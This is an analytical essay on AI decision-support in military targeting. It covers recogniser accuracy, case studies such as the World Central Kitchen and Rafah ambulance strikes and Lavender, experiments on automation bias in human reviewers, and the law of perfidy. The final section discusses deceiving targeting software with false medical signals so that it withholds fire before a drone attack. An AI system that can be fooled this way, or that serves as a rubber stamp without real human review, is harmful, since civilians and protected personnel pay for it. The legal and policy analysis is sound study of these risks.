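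The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are dated and may be far too low for the software that US forces used in 2026. They also measure only overall accuracy, so they do not show how often Maven missed a hospital or labelled one as something else.

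Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a more recent estimate. He told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. This is one practitioner's impression of a different system, and soldiers use camouflage to avoid being found, whereas medical staff usually want their hospital to be recognised. But a field hospital may be just as hard to find if its emblem is hidden to avoid revealing nearby troops.

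The percentage on the screen can also mislead. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force targeting system that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson said it had been trained on the wrong data. The percentages in the ambulance example have the same weakness, because the formula makes them look like probabilities whether or not they match how often the program is right.

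There is less published work on recognising emblems. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, applied Faster R-CNN to video of a mobile military hospital. The program drew boxes around tents, trucks and the red crosses on them. A simple rule can then match a cross to a tent if the cross's box lies inside the tent's box. The demonstration shows that a standard recogniser can find emblems in clear daylight video, but examples of successful detections do not show how often it misses them.

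Devitt and colleagues suggest that such technology could have saved medical workers in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition attacked hospitals by mistake. But they also point out that many pilots use infrared images, in which a coloured marking may not stand out. A program analysing the same images could therefore have missed the emblem too.

Hinck and colleagues propose a recogniser for emblems and for wounded or surrendering people, and point to the success of road-sign recognition in cars. Road signs are easier to recognise because they have standard sizes, face the driver and reflect headlights, and the car keeps getting closer to them. An emblem on a roof may be kilometres away and partly hidden. Hinck and colleagues put the range for recognising passive signs and symbols at only about 100 metres in their own comparison of technologies. A weapon that first recognises an emblem at that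 distance has very little time to turn away, so decision-support software would need a better view much earlier.

### Why aid convoys can look military

Aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles because the roads are dangerous. They store supplies in guarded compounds to prevent theft, use a lot of radio and telephone equipment, and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage. Just Security points out that all of these can resemble military activity on video and in intercepted signals. A program trained on military convoys may therefore give an aid convoy a high score for reasons unrelated to hostile intent.

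Most of the organisations involved use their own logos instead of the distinctive emblem, so a recogniser would have to learn a large and changing collection. A red crescent on an ambulance should be easier to learn because the law defines its basic form. Two attacks in Gaza involved both kinds of marking. Public accounts of both attacks describe soldiers identifying the vehicles, and there is no evidence that AI selected them.

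### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

The charity's convoy had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military before drones killed seven people on the night of 1 April 2024. The Australian government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (DFAT, 2024) records that three of the dead were British security staff. The cars carried the charity's logo, including on at least one roof.

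The soldiers first became suspicious of the aid trucks. The military later showed reporters video of a gunman firing from the top of one, which the Associated Press could not independently verify. After the trucks had unloaded at a warehouse, an officer thought he saw a gunman get into one of the charity's cars. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the passenger was unarmed, and the military said he might have been carrying a bag. A drone hit that car, then a second car the survivors had reached, and then a third.

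According to Michigan Public (2024), the Israeli military said the cameras could not identify the logos on the roofs because it was dark. The Jerusalem Post adds that the drone unit was using thermal imaging, which did not show the logos. This is consistent with the ICRC's tests, in which a thermal camera did not show ordinary painted crosses even from 50 metres away. *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers Bears Hallmarks of Israeli Precision* (2024), a Bellingcat analysis published the day after the attack, judged that the logo would probably have been visible from above, but said this depended on the sensor, so Bellingcat and the military can both be right. If the drone also had a camera that could have shown the logo, the question is why the crew did not use it.

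The invisible logo only partly explains the attack. In the military's account, the drone unit had an order not to attack, but thought the order no longer applied once the cars left the warehouse. The soldiers believed either that these were different vehicles or that about four Hamas members had joined or taken over the convoy. A readable logo would have been strong evidence against the first belief but not the second, since a hijacked aid car still has its logo.

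Evidence from Nochi Mendel, the colonel who ordered the strikes, points to the second belief. In September 2026, the Irish Examiner's *‘Guilt by association’* reported that he considered the workers potential targets because they had briefly been near armed guards whom he assumed to be from Hamas. The assumption was groundless. Asked whether the presence of armed men made the whole convoy a target, he answered, "Certainly." A recogniser that correctly labelled the logo might not have changed his mind.

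The procedure was also weak. The army's rules required soldiers to have more than one reason for visually identifying something as a threat, but Israel Hayom's *IDF dismisses 2 officers over deadly drone strikes on aid workers* (2024) reported that the colonel relied on one major's observation from grainy video. World Central Kitchen did not accept that the Israeli military could credibly investigate itself. Australia, which had lost a citizen, appointed Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to review Israel's response. ABC News' *Australian inquiry blames Israeli military failings for fatal drone attack* reported that he found serious failures to follow procedure, mistaken identification and bad decisions. Middle East Eye quotes his view that "a level of confirmation bias" probably made these errors worse. He did not believe that Israeli forces had knowingly attacked the charity.

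### The ambulances near Rafah, March 2025

On 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers fired on ambulances and other emergency vehicles in the Tel al-Sultan district of Rafah, in southern Gaza. They killed 15 people: eight paramedics from the Palestine Red Crescent, six civil defence workers and a UN employee. The attack happened before dawn, and most of the victims had come to look for an ambulance crew that soldiers had shot at earlier that night.

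The Israeli military first said the vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency lights. In early April, The New York Times published a video from the phone of one of the dead paramedics. It shows marked ambulances and a fire engine with their headlights and flashing lights on. Crew members in reflective uniforms get out, and then the shooting starts. The military withdrew its statement about the lights.

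The military summarised its own inquiry on 20 April, reporting professional failures and breaches of orders. It said the deputy battalion commander at the scene had not recognised the vehicles as ambulances because of poor visibility at night, and that flashing lights are harder to see through night-vision equipment. The military dismissed him, citing his incomplete and inaccurate report. It also said that six of the dead were Hamas members but published no evidence, and the Red Crescent rejected the claim.

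The video reliably shows that the lights were on, which disproves the military's first statement. But a phone in the convoy records a different view from a soldier's night-vision device, so the video doesn't establish what the commander saw. The ICRC's older tests still make the explanation look weak. Observers without special equipment could recognise a flashing blue light on a helicopter from up to 10 kilometres away at dusk and at night. The ambulances had different lights, but soldiers who doubted what their equipment showed could have tried looking without it.

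These ambulances had better visual markings than the charity's cars because they combined a legally recognised emblem with lights visible in the dark. A recogniser would have needed video that showed these markings, and the soldiers would have needed to check its output before firing. Even then, it could only have shown that the vehicles looked like ambulances, and the soldiers might still have believed that Hamas was using them.

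### Playgrounds, entrances and other signs of use

Ordinary schools are not allowed to display the distinctive emblem, so software that looks only for emblems will miss them. To find them, software has to look for signs that people use a building as a school. These signs are often larger than an emblem, so they remain visible at lower resolution. A basketball court measuring 28 by 15 metres fills about 93 by 50 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. At 3 metres per pixel, it still fills about 9 by 5 pixels, while a 3-metre cross fills only one.

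A basketball court alone is weak evidence of a school, because military bases can have one too. In Minab, the new wall and separate public entrances were stronger evidence, since they suggested that people no longer entered the building through the base. Together with a playground and painted walls, they made the building much more likely to be a school than a naval store. Image-recognition software could label each feature, but someone would still have to combine the labels or train a second program to do it.

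Comparing images from different dates also helps. A program can flag a new wall even if it has no label for a school, and an analyst can then find out why the wall is there. But the program needs an image from before the change, and it has to ignore differences caused by shadows, seasons and parked cars. If the database already has a label for the site, the program should show analysts the change without presenting that label as the answer.

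Signs of civilian use that involve people depend on the time and day. A schoolyard may be full at 10 a.m. and empty an hour later, and in Iran it will usually be empty on a Friday. One picture of an empty yard is therefore weak evidence of whether the school is open. Several pictures from school days are better evidence, but in a fast campaign planners may have only the latest one.

Signs of how a building is used can also mislead. At Kunduz, the people outside the hospital seemed to confirm that it was the Taliban building. It would have been more useful to ask whether the same scene was just as likely at a hospital at night. Ambulances at an entrance or patients on stretchers would have distinguished a hospital from a Taliban building better than a count of people.

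Some protected sites show almost no sign of their use from above. Devitt and colleagues note that medical staff may work in a tent or an ordinary building. A clinic in the back room of a house may have no emblem, ambulance or separate entrance. An image recogniser will probably label it "house", which is correct given what the image shows. A neighbour or an aid worker may know about the clinic, but the people reviewing the target need that information too.

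## What human reviewers catch and miss

A clinic in the back room of a house may go unnoticed unless the person reviewing the nomination checks further. The reviewer can telephone an aid agency, ask for a newer image or question the label on the screen, but may not do so if they trust the software, are already convinced about the target or have a long queue of other nominations.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

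Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a school that the software has labeled a depot. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the software raised no alert, for instance by assuming that no clinic is nearby because a radial search found none.

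Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, can occur without automation. At Kunduz, the crew trusted the description they had received over their corrected targeting system, when trusting the system more would have saved the hospital. Psychologists call the rejection of good automated advice "algorithm aversion". Training crews to distrust computers could reduce automation bias but make a mistake like the one at Kunduz more likely.

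The biases can also reinforce each other. Once a reviewer accepts the software's label of "military" for a building, people standing outside it start to look like guards.

Experts disagree about which bias explains why the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected the identification. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the system showed the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. The first account better fits the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing on a normal airliner's route, while crew members reported a descending fighter.

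### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

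In the easier rounds, participants could see enough in the picture to check the recommendation. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and members of the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds if they had read that their adviser was thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent if they had read that it was still undergoing tests. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them.

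Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to reject. They roughly match the number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser. Participants could also revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as a reviewer approving a school as a target because no alert appeared.

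The largest experiment tested 2,015 personnel from the Israeli military, which already had such software, on a replica of a real targeting system (*Black Box Warfare*, Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026). They showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and that more detailed information removed the difference.

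Shereshevsky presents this as evidence against the common assumption that soldiers rubber-stamp what a machine proposes, but stresses that it is one study with clear limitations. It is the best evidence so far on whether they do. But the reported result concerns willingness to approve a strike, and a sceptical reviewer may reject lawful targets and still miss a hospital. Extra detail could also be harmful, because an on-screen explanation drawn from a false record may persuade a reviewer who would otherwise have hesitated.

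In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed trainee officers video clips in which a person pulled out a weapon or a harmless object, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some an incorrect one and some none. The labels had no statistically significant effect, either on 54 participants who saw clear footage or on 27 who saw darker, blurred footage. With so few people, especially in the second group, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

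The trainees made many mistakes of their own. In one set of clear clips, their estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the person held a rifle but 32 per cent when the person held a camera, which the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels did not measurably improve the trainees' decisions. An accurate "hospital" label might likewise fail to stop someone who is sure they saw something else.

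People deferred much more in an American experiment. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 participants a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent, close to chance.

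Much of the contrast is probably because West Point cadets could check the wings in front of them, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory. Those who gave way had also been less confident to begin with. Whether a reviewer of a military target catches the software's mistakes therefore probably depends largely on whether they can check the evidence needed to contradict it.

Time pressure makes people somewhat more likely to defer to AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, measured the weight people gave to AI advice on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, and more experienced participants relied on the advice less. Reviewers may also defer more to reliable software, because someone who has seen 500 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect that the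 next one will be a school. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that their trust in AI depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. He measured what officers said they would trust, which may differ from what they do in practice. None of these experiments measured how often serving officers miss a protected site.

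### The arithmetic of tempo

If a command nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one reviewer working nonstop has about 86 seconds for each. Fifty reviewers working nonstop can spend 72 minutes on each target, or 24 minutes if they each work an eight-hour shift. If two of them must examine every target during those shifts, each has 12 minutes per target.

The table applies the same calculation to the average pace of US strikes in the 2026 war against Iran and to a much higher rate of 1,000 targets an hour. US Central Command claimed to be generating targets at that rate, according to the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the law scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett.

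| Pace | One reviewer without rest | 50 reviewers without rest | 50 reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 a day | 4 minutes | 3.5 hours | 71 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour, all day | 3.6 seconds | 3 minutes | 1 minute |

These are averages for targets that staff must review on the day. Planners may have examined a fixed base years earlier, and a command may generate many targets that it never considers striking. But an old review saves time only if the site has not changed, which someone has to check.

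### What a reviewer has to look up

To establish that a building is protected, a reviewer needs answers to several questions, and few of the answers are in the nomination itself.

| Question | Where the answer may be |
|---|---|
| What is the building used for now? | Images from several working days, business listings, aid agencies, local contacts |
| Is it on the no-strike list under another name or number? | A search of the list by location and outline |
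| Who first called it military, and when? | The original observation, as opposed to later documents that copied it |
| Has the site changed since then? | Older and newer images side by side, and notes in other intelligence tools |
| Is the aim point on the protected side of a boundary? | Building outlines and recent images of walls and entrances |
| If a hospital has been misused, did someone give a warning that went unheeded? | The command's records and its legal adviser |

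A reviewer with 86 seconds can perhaps answer one of these. Software linked to these sources can collect much of the material in advance.

Without outside sources, neither extra time nor a second reviewer helps to find outdated records. Suppose 1,000 records describe buildings as naval stores, but ten of the buildings are now schools. If the screen shows only the label, the coordinates and the stored description, a reviewer cannot tell the ten false records from the 990 true ones. A reviewer who rejects 100 at random will on average stop one strike on a school and 99 on naval stores.

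Reviewers can use a record's date to identify which entries deserve suspicion, and a recent image beside the label may contradict it. Both are useful because they add information that the label does not contain. Before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, however, reviewers compared the target's entry with information from the original nomination, so the two predictably agreed.

### The Kabul drone strike, August 2021

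On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed about 170 civilians and 13 US troops at the city's airport. Intelligence suggested that the Islamic State's Afghan branch was planning another attack and would use a white Toyota Corolla.

A strike team followed one such car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team saw him make stops, pick up passengers and load containers, and concluded that he was preparing a car bomb. The containers held water. Each of these actions was just as likely on an aid worker's ordinary working day, so together they added little evidence of an attack. The team saw a pattern in them because it already suspected a plot.

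Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" but found no violation of law or criminal negligence, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). His full report is classified. Janes reports that Said had no reason to doubt the intelligence itself and thought the mistake was linking it to that particular house and car. NZ Herald reports that video showed at least one child near the site minutes before the strike.

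Commanders had denied that the strike was rushed, but Said partly disagreed. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) quotes him as finding the time too short to reach "conclusions that are really sound". The team still had more than 300 times as long as the 86 seconds in the calculation above, but the extra hours helped little while the team took each new scene as support for the same belief.

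One of Said's proposals was to place someone with the strike team to question its conclusions. Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) calls this a "red team". This targets confirmation bias, but that person also needs the authority to stop the strike. A sensor operator at Kunduz voiced doubts about the building, and the crew attacked it anyway. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes Said's remedies as modest and notes that he confined them to self-defence strikes against imminent threats.

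The suggestion that software matched the scene to a car-bomb pattern remains speculation. The published findings describe people misreading what they watched.

### Short reviews in Gaza

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants (Fortune, 2024). The investigation included testimony from six intelligence officers. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (Outside the Beltway, *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*).

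The investigation reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Sources told +972 that officers used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Checking the target's sex can catch a few errors, but it does not show whether a man is a fighter or whether there is a clinic in the building where he sleeps.

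The Israeli military rejects this account. According to Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, the military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE gives the Israeli position that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The article also recognises over-trust in AI output as a challenge. NZ Herald describes a procedure in which an analyst vets the software's recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the list of approved targets.

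Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. An NZ Herald article supports the broader point that people set the rules. In it, Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, says the military now accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. A reviewer who applied that limit could approve a very destructive strike without any automation bias.

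The accounts may describe different steps. An officer could have spent 20 seconds confirming a name while colleagues later examined the location and the expected harm. The anonymous officers had first-hand experience but may not have seen the whole process. The military's account describes what the procedure requires, but not how carefully staff followed it. Logs of overrides and review times would help settle this, but the military has not published any.

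The testimony also seems to conflict with the aversion Israeli personnel showed in *Black Box Warfare*. Volunteers who knew researchers were studying their judgement may have taken more care than officers with dozens of names to clear in a shift.

### Does AI give reviewers more time?

Supporters of targeting software expect it to take over routine work and leave people freer to think about the law and the likely consequences. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this division of labour but places it in "a perfect world". Software such as Palantir's may also find civilians whom people overlook. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armed forces improve their record.

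Whether reviewers gain anything from machine assistance depends on how a command uses the time saved. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Civilians would be much safer if the rest were assigned to check buildings, but if their positions were cut, 20 people would have to notice everything that 2,000 might have noticed.

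Critics expect commands to use the time AI saves to carry out more strikes. Dorsey and Moffett argue in the Lieber Institute article that AI produces more targets without necessarily making targeting more accurate. Spink cited a Washington Post investigation that found Israel used AI to keep up the pace of its strikes after exhausting a list of Hamas targets it had compiled over years.

Shereshevsky has a related concern about lawful attacks. The law permits but does not require armed forces to strike military objectives, and limited capacity has always left many targets untouched. He imagines a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. That is 18,250 a year, about 180 times as many. If the force struck them all, its error rate would have to fall to about 1/180 of the old rate to keep the number of mistaken strikes constant.

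Human restraint can disappear when software assists targeting. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an American F-16 pilot, was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan that came under fire from buildings in a town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and his wingman held back because families might be nearby, and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest protecting such restraint by law, for example by presuming an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that this might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software.

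Crootof thinks blaming AI distracts from the Pentagon's poor process for choosing targets. Confirmation bias led to the deaths in Kunduz and Kabul without any known AI recommendation. She cites research, covering more than 2,000 incidents, that found misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, so careful identification need not reduce military success. The bypassed warnings and staffing cuts before the Minab strike support her argument.

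The software may still be at fault, and Crootof warns that AI can spread old errors faster and add new ones. But the Pentagon decides how many target nominations each reviewer must handle, which records the reviewer can open, and whether an unresolved doubt stops a strike.

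## False use of emblems and its effect on automated checks

Fighters sometimes disguise themselves with emblems, medical clothing or aid workers' vests, and image-recognition software cannot distinguish a genuine red cross from an identical one on an ammunition truck. A reviewer who sees a red cross on a roof therefore has some reason to doubt that the building is a hospital, but attackers who doubt emblems too readily will attack real hospitals.

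### Perfidy, improper use and lawful ruses

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy". Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that confidence. The treaty's examples include pretending to surrender, be wounded or be a civilian. Strictly speaking, the deception alone is perfidy, but lawyers often use the word for the whole forbidden act.

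Article 38 forbids improper use of the distinctive emblem, the flag of truce and other recognised signs. According to *Cyber deception during armed conflict*, a legal scenario from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, improper use means any use other than the intended one. The ban is absolute, so it applies even if the misuse harms nobody. Under Article 39, soldiers may never use the flags, insignia or uniforms of neutral states, and they may not use the enemy's while attacking or to help their own military operations.

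Ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, are lawful as long as they break no other rule and do not abuse the enemy's trust in legal protection. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes only the most harmful deceptions war crimes.

| Conduct | Example | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfidy | Soldiers reach a checkpoint in an ambulance with a red cross and shoot the guards who let them approach | Forbidden | War crime if it kills or wounds |
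| Improper use of an emblem | An army paints a red cross on an ammunition truck so that drones leave it alone | Forbidden, even if nobody is hurt | War crime in an international conflict if it causes death or serious injury |
| Ruse | An army places inflatable tanks in a field to draw fire | Lawful | No crime |

States disagree about whether the law forbids capturing an enemy by perfidy. The ICRC holds that customary law does, while the United States accepts only the ban on killing and wounding by perfidy. This disagreement affects both cases below.

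### The Colombian hostage rescue, July 2008

On 2 July 2008 Colombian soldiers and intelligence agents freed 15 hostages from the FARC, a guerrilla group that had fought the government for decades. One was Ingrid Betancourt, a politician whom the FARC had kidnapped in 2002. Dehn recounts in *Permissible Perfidy?* how the rescuers posed as an invented humanitarian organisation, with a white helicopter, a stylised red bird as its logo and a fake television crew. The guerrillas thought the organisation would fly the hostages to another camp. The helicopter took off after 22 minutes with the hostages, the local commander and another guerrilla on board, and the rescuers overpowered the two guerrillas.

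One rescuer had worn a real emblem. ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem* reproduces a CNN report about photographs of a team member in a bib with a red cross and the French words for "International Committee Geneva". President Álvaro Uribe admitted the misuse two weeks after the rescue and apologised to the ICRC. He said the officer had put on the bib because he was frightened when he saw how many guerrillas were waiting at the landing site. But CNN's source said the photographs were taken before take-off. In August, Colombian television broadcast video that also showed the emblem before the operation began. Swissinfo's *ICRC “deplores” improper use of emblem* reported that the ICRC then spoke of apparently "deliberate misuse".

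Using the bib was plainly unlawful. Human Rights Watch (2008) noted that Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars and binds Colombia, forbids combatants to use the emblem. A legal expert told CNN that the misuse could also be a war crime. The war crime claim is doubtful, because the relevant provisions of Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute require death or serious injury, and the rescue caused neither.

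Dehn, a US Army lawyer who taught at West Point, is more interested in the invented organisation, a part of the disguise that hardly anyone criticised. He considers it a lawful ruse as far as it served only to free the hostages, since its logo belonged to no recognised body. But the rescuers also used it to capture two enemies who believed they were dealing with protected civilians, which meets every element of perfidy in Article 37. It is less clear whether that rule applied, because the article itself covers international conflicts and Dehn finds little evidence for a customary ban on perfidious capture in civil wars.

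He still thinks an exception for capture would be a bad rule. Whether a capture stays bloodless depends partly on luck and on how the victims react. The captured commander's side reported that the rescuers had struck the two men and injected them with a sedative, either of which could have killed them. The deception also endangers later aid missions, because guerrillas who have heard of it may shoot at the next white helicopter.

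A recogniser could have correctly labelled the red cross on the bib, even though the wearer was a soldier. The red bird would have been an unfamiliar logo, which software could not safely treat as proof of either an aid mission or a trick.

### The raid on Ibn Sina hospital, January 2024

Before dawn on 30 January 2024, a disguised Israeli team entered Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank, and killed three Palestinian men. PCHR (2024), a statement by the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights and two other groups, describes soldiers dressed as medical workers, women and patients. One of the dead was Mohammed Jalamneh, a Hamas commander. The Israeli military said he was hiding in the hospital while planning an imminent attack. The others were two brothers from Islamic Jihad, Mohammed Al-Ghazzawi and Basel Al-Ghazzawi, who was a patient there. The hospital's medical director said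 the team had killed the men in their sleep.

The Intercept (2024), in an article reposted by Radio Free as *Here Are the Laws Plausibly Broken by Israel in Its Raid* (2024), concluded that the raid had probably violated the ban on perfidy. Israel has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in the article that Israel's Supreme Court accepts customary law as binding. In his view, pretending to be medical staff or civilians would be perfidious. The Jerusalem Post reported that UN experts went further and called the disguise "prima facie" a war crime.

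Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, considered such conclusions premature. In the Lieber Institute's *The Ibn Sina Hospital Raid and International Humanitarian Law* (2024), published two days after the raid, he argues that customary law does not forbid capture by perfidy and that the team may have wanted to take Jalamneh alive. Video shows the soldiers still carrying a wheelchair after they had drawn their weapons, when it no longer served as a disguise. He also thinks the deception ended when they drew their weapons, because anyone watching could then see a military operation.

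The wheelchair is some evidence that the team planned to capture Jalamneh, but they killed three people, and nobody in this debate disputes that customary law forbids killing by perfidy. The argument about timing depends on what the disguise achieved. If it got the team past Hamas lookouts, it may have helped cause the deaths even though the soldiers dropped it minutes later. The American broadcaster ABC News noted that it was unclear whether the disguise was used to enter the building or to win the targets' confidence.

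The director's account that the men were asleep would weaken the charge of perfidy, because the disguise would not have deceived them. It may have deceived hospital staff, but in CCDCOE's analysis of a different case, deceiving civilians does not count as inviting an adversary's confidence. The director's account would strengthen a separate charge over Basel Al-Ghazzawi, since the law forbids attacking a wounded fighter who can no longer take part in hostilities. Reports that he was paralysed support that charge, but the Israeli military denied them. Schmitt adds that even a badly wounded man might still have been helping to plan attacks.

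Schmitt treats this as a use of medical clothing rather than misuse of an emblem, and finds no general ban on pretending to be medical personnel. If the team wore no emblem, an emblem recogniser would have had nothing to detect. Software that treats a white coat or a wheelchair as a sign of civilian use would have been easier to deceive.

### Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy

In Colombia, the guerrillas believed the disguise. The legal question is harder when false medical signs deceive only software, because Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence and belief. CCDCOE gives a hypothetical example in which attackers impersonate a medical provider to a commander's wireless insulin pump, which then delivers a fatal overdose without anyone on the commander's side being deceived. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations,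 records a disagreement among its experts about a similar case with a pacemaker. Most saw a violation of the ban on perfidy, but others thought that the confidence had to be a human's.

Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, sides with the minority. He argues that computers process information but have no beliefs, and that an adversary who can be killed or injured must be a person. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime likewise requires the perpetrator to have invited the confidence of "one or more persons". Price also objects that a ban on deceiving machines in this way would rule out most military cyber operations, because most of cyberspace is civilian and malware usually hides by resembling civilian code. He expects armed forces to guard their own systems as they guard their passwords. An enemy may lawfully steal and use those passwords.

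Two later writers at first took a similar position. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, favoured the view that machines only execute their programming, so nobody can fool them in the legal sense. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, strongly doubted that current law covers deceiving an autonomous system, because such a system cannot trust anyone.

In 2026 both joined Samuel White of the National University of Singapore in arguing the opposite. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits medical signals. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as protected and withholds fire, and the convoy then releases attack drones that kill people. The paper proposes to define reliance by its effect, so that software has relied on a signal if it holds back an otherwise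 lawful attack because of that signal. The proposal covers only deliberate deception by the people who design or operate the attacking system, so no court would have to decide whether a machine had intentions.

The paper's main argument is that armies face a "compliance paradox". The more faithfully an army programs its systems to respect medical signs, the more easily an unscrupulous enemy can exploit them. If the law allowed this exploitation, armies would have a reason to make their software ignore those signs.

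Price argues that a false pacemaker update is perfidy if the patient has to approve it on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically. He considers the strongest objection to this view to be that the patient dies either way. He replies that the ban on perfidy exists to preserve trust between people, and that killing an enemy commander is not unlawful in itself.

This reply is more convincing for the pacemaker than for the convoy. As Price explains, the pacemaker's software does not check anyone's legal status, but the software in the convoy example does, because its designers want it to obey the law. His comparison with passwords is also weaker here. He accepts that emblems deserve more protection than passwords because they cannot work if their users hide or constantly change them, and the same is true of a public medical signal.

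The effect-based reading therefore fits the rule's purpose better, but Price's reading is closer to its wording, which matters especially in criminal law. A court could adopt the effect-based reading of Article 37 and still acquit the accused, because the definition of the crime requires that a person be deceived.

The gap is smaller with decision-support software than with autonomous weapons. If an analyst reads "medical convoy" on the screen and drops the target nomination, whoever sent the falsely marked convoy has deceived a human, which Kwik recognised in 2024 would be an easier case for perfidy. The difficulty returns if the software removes the convoy from the queue before anyone sees it.

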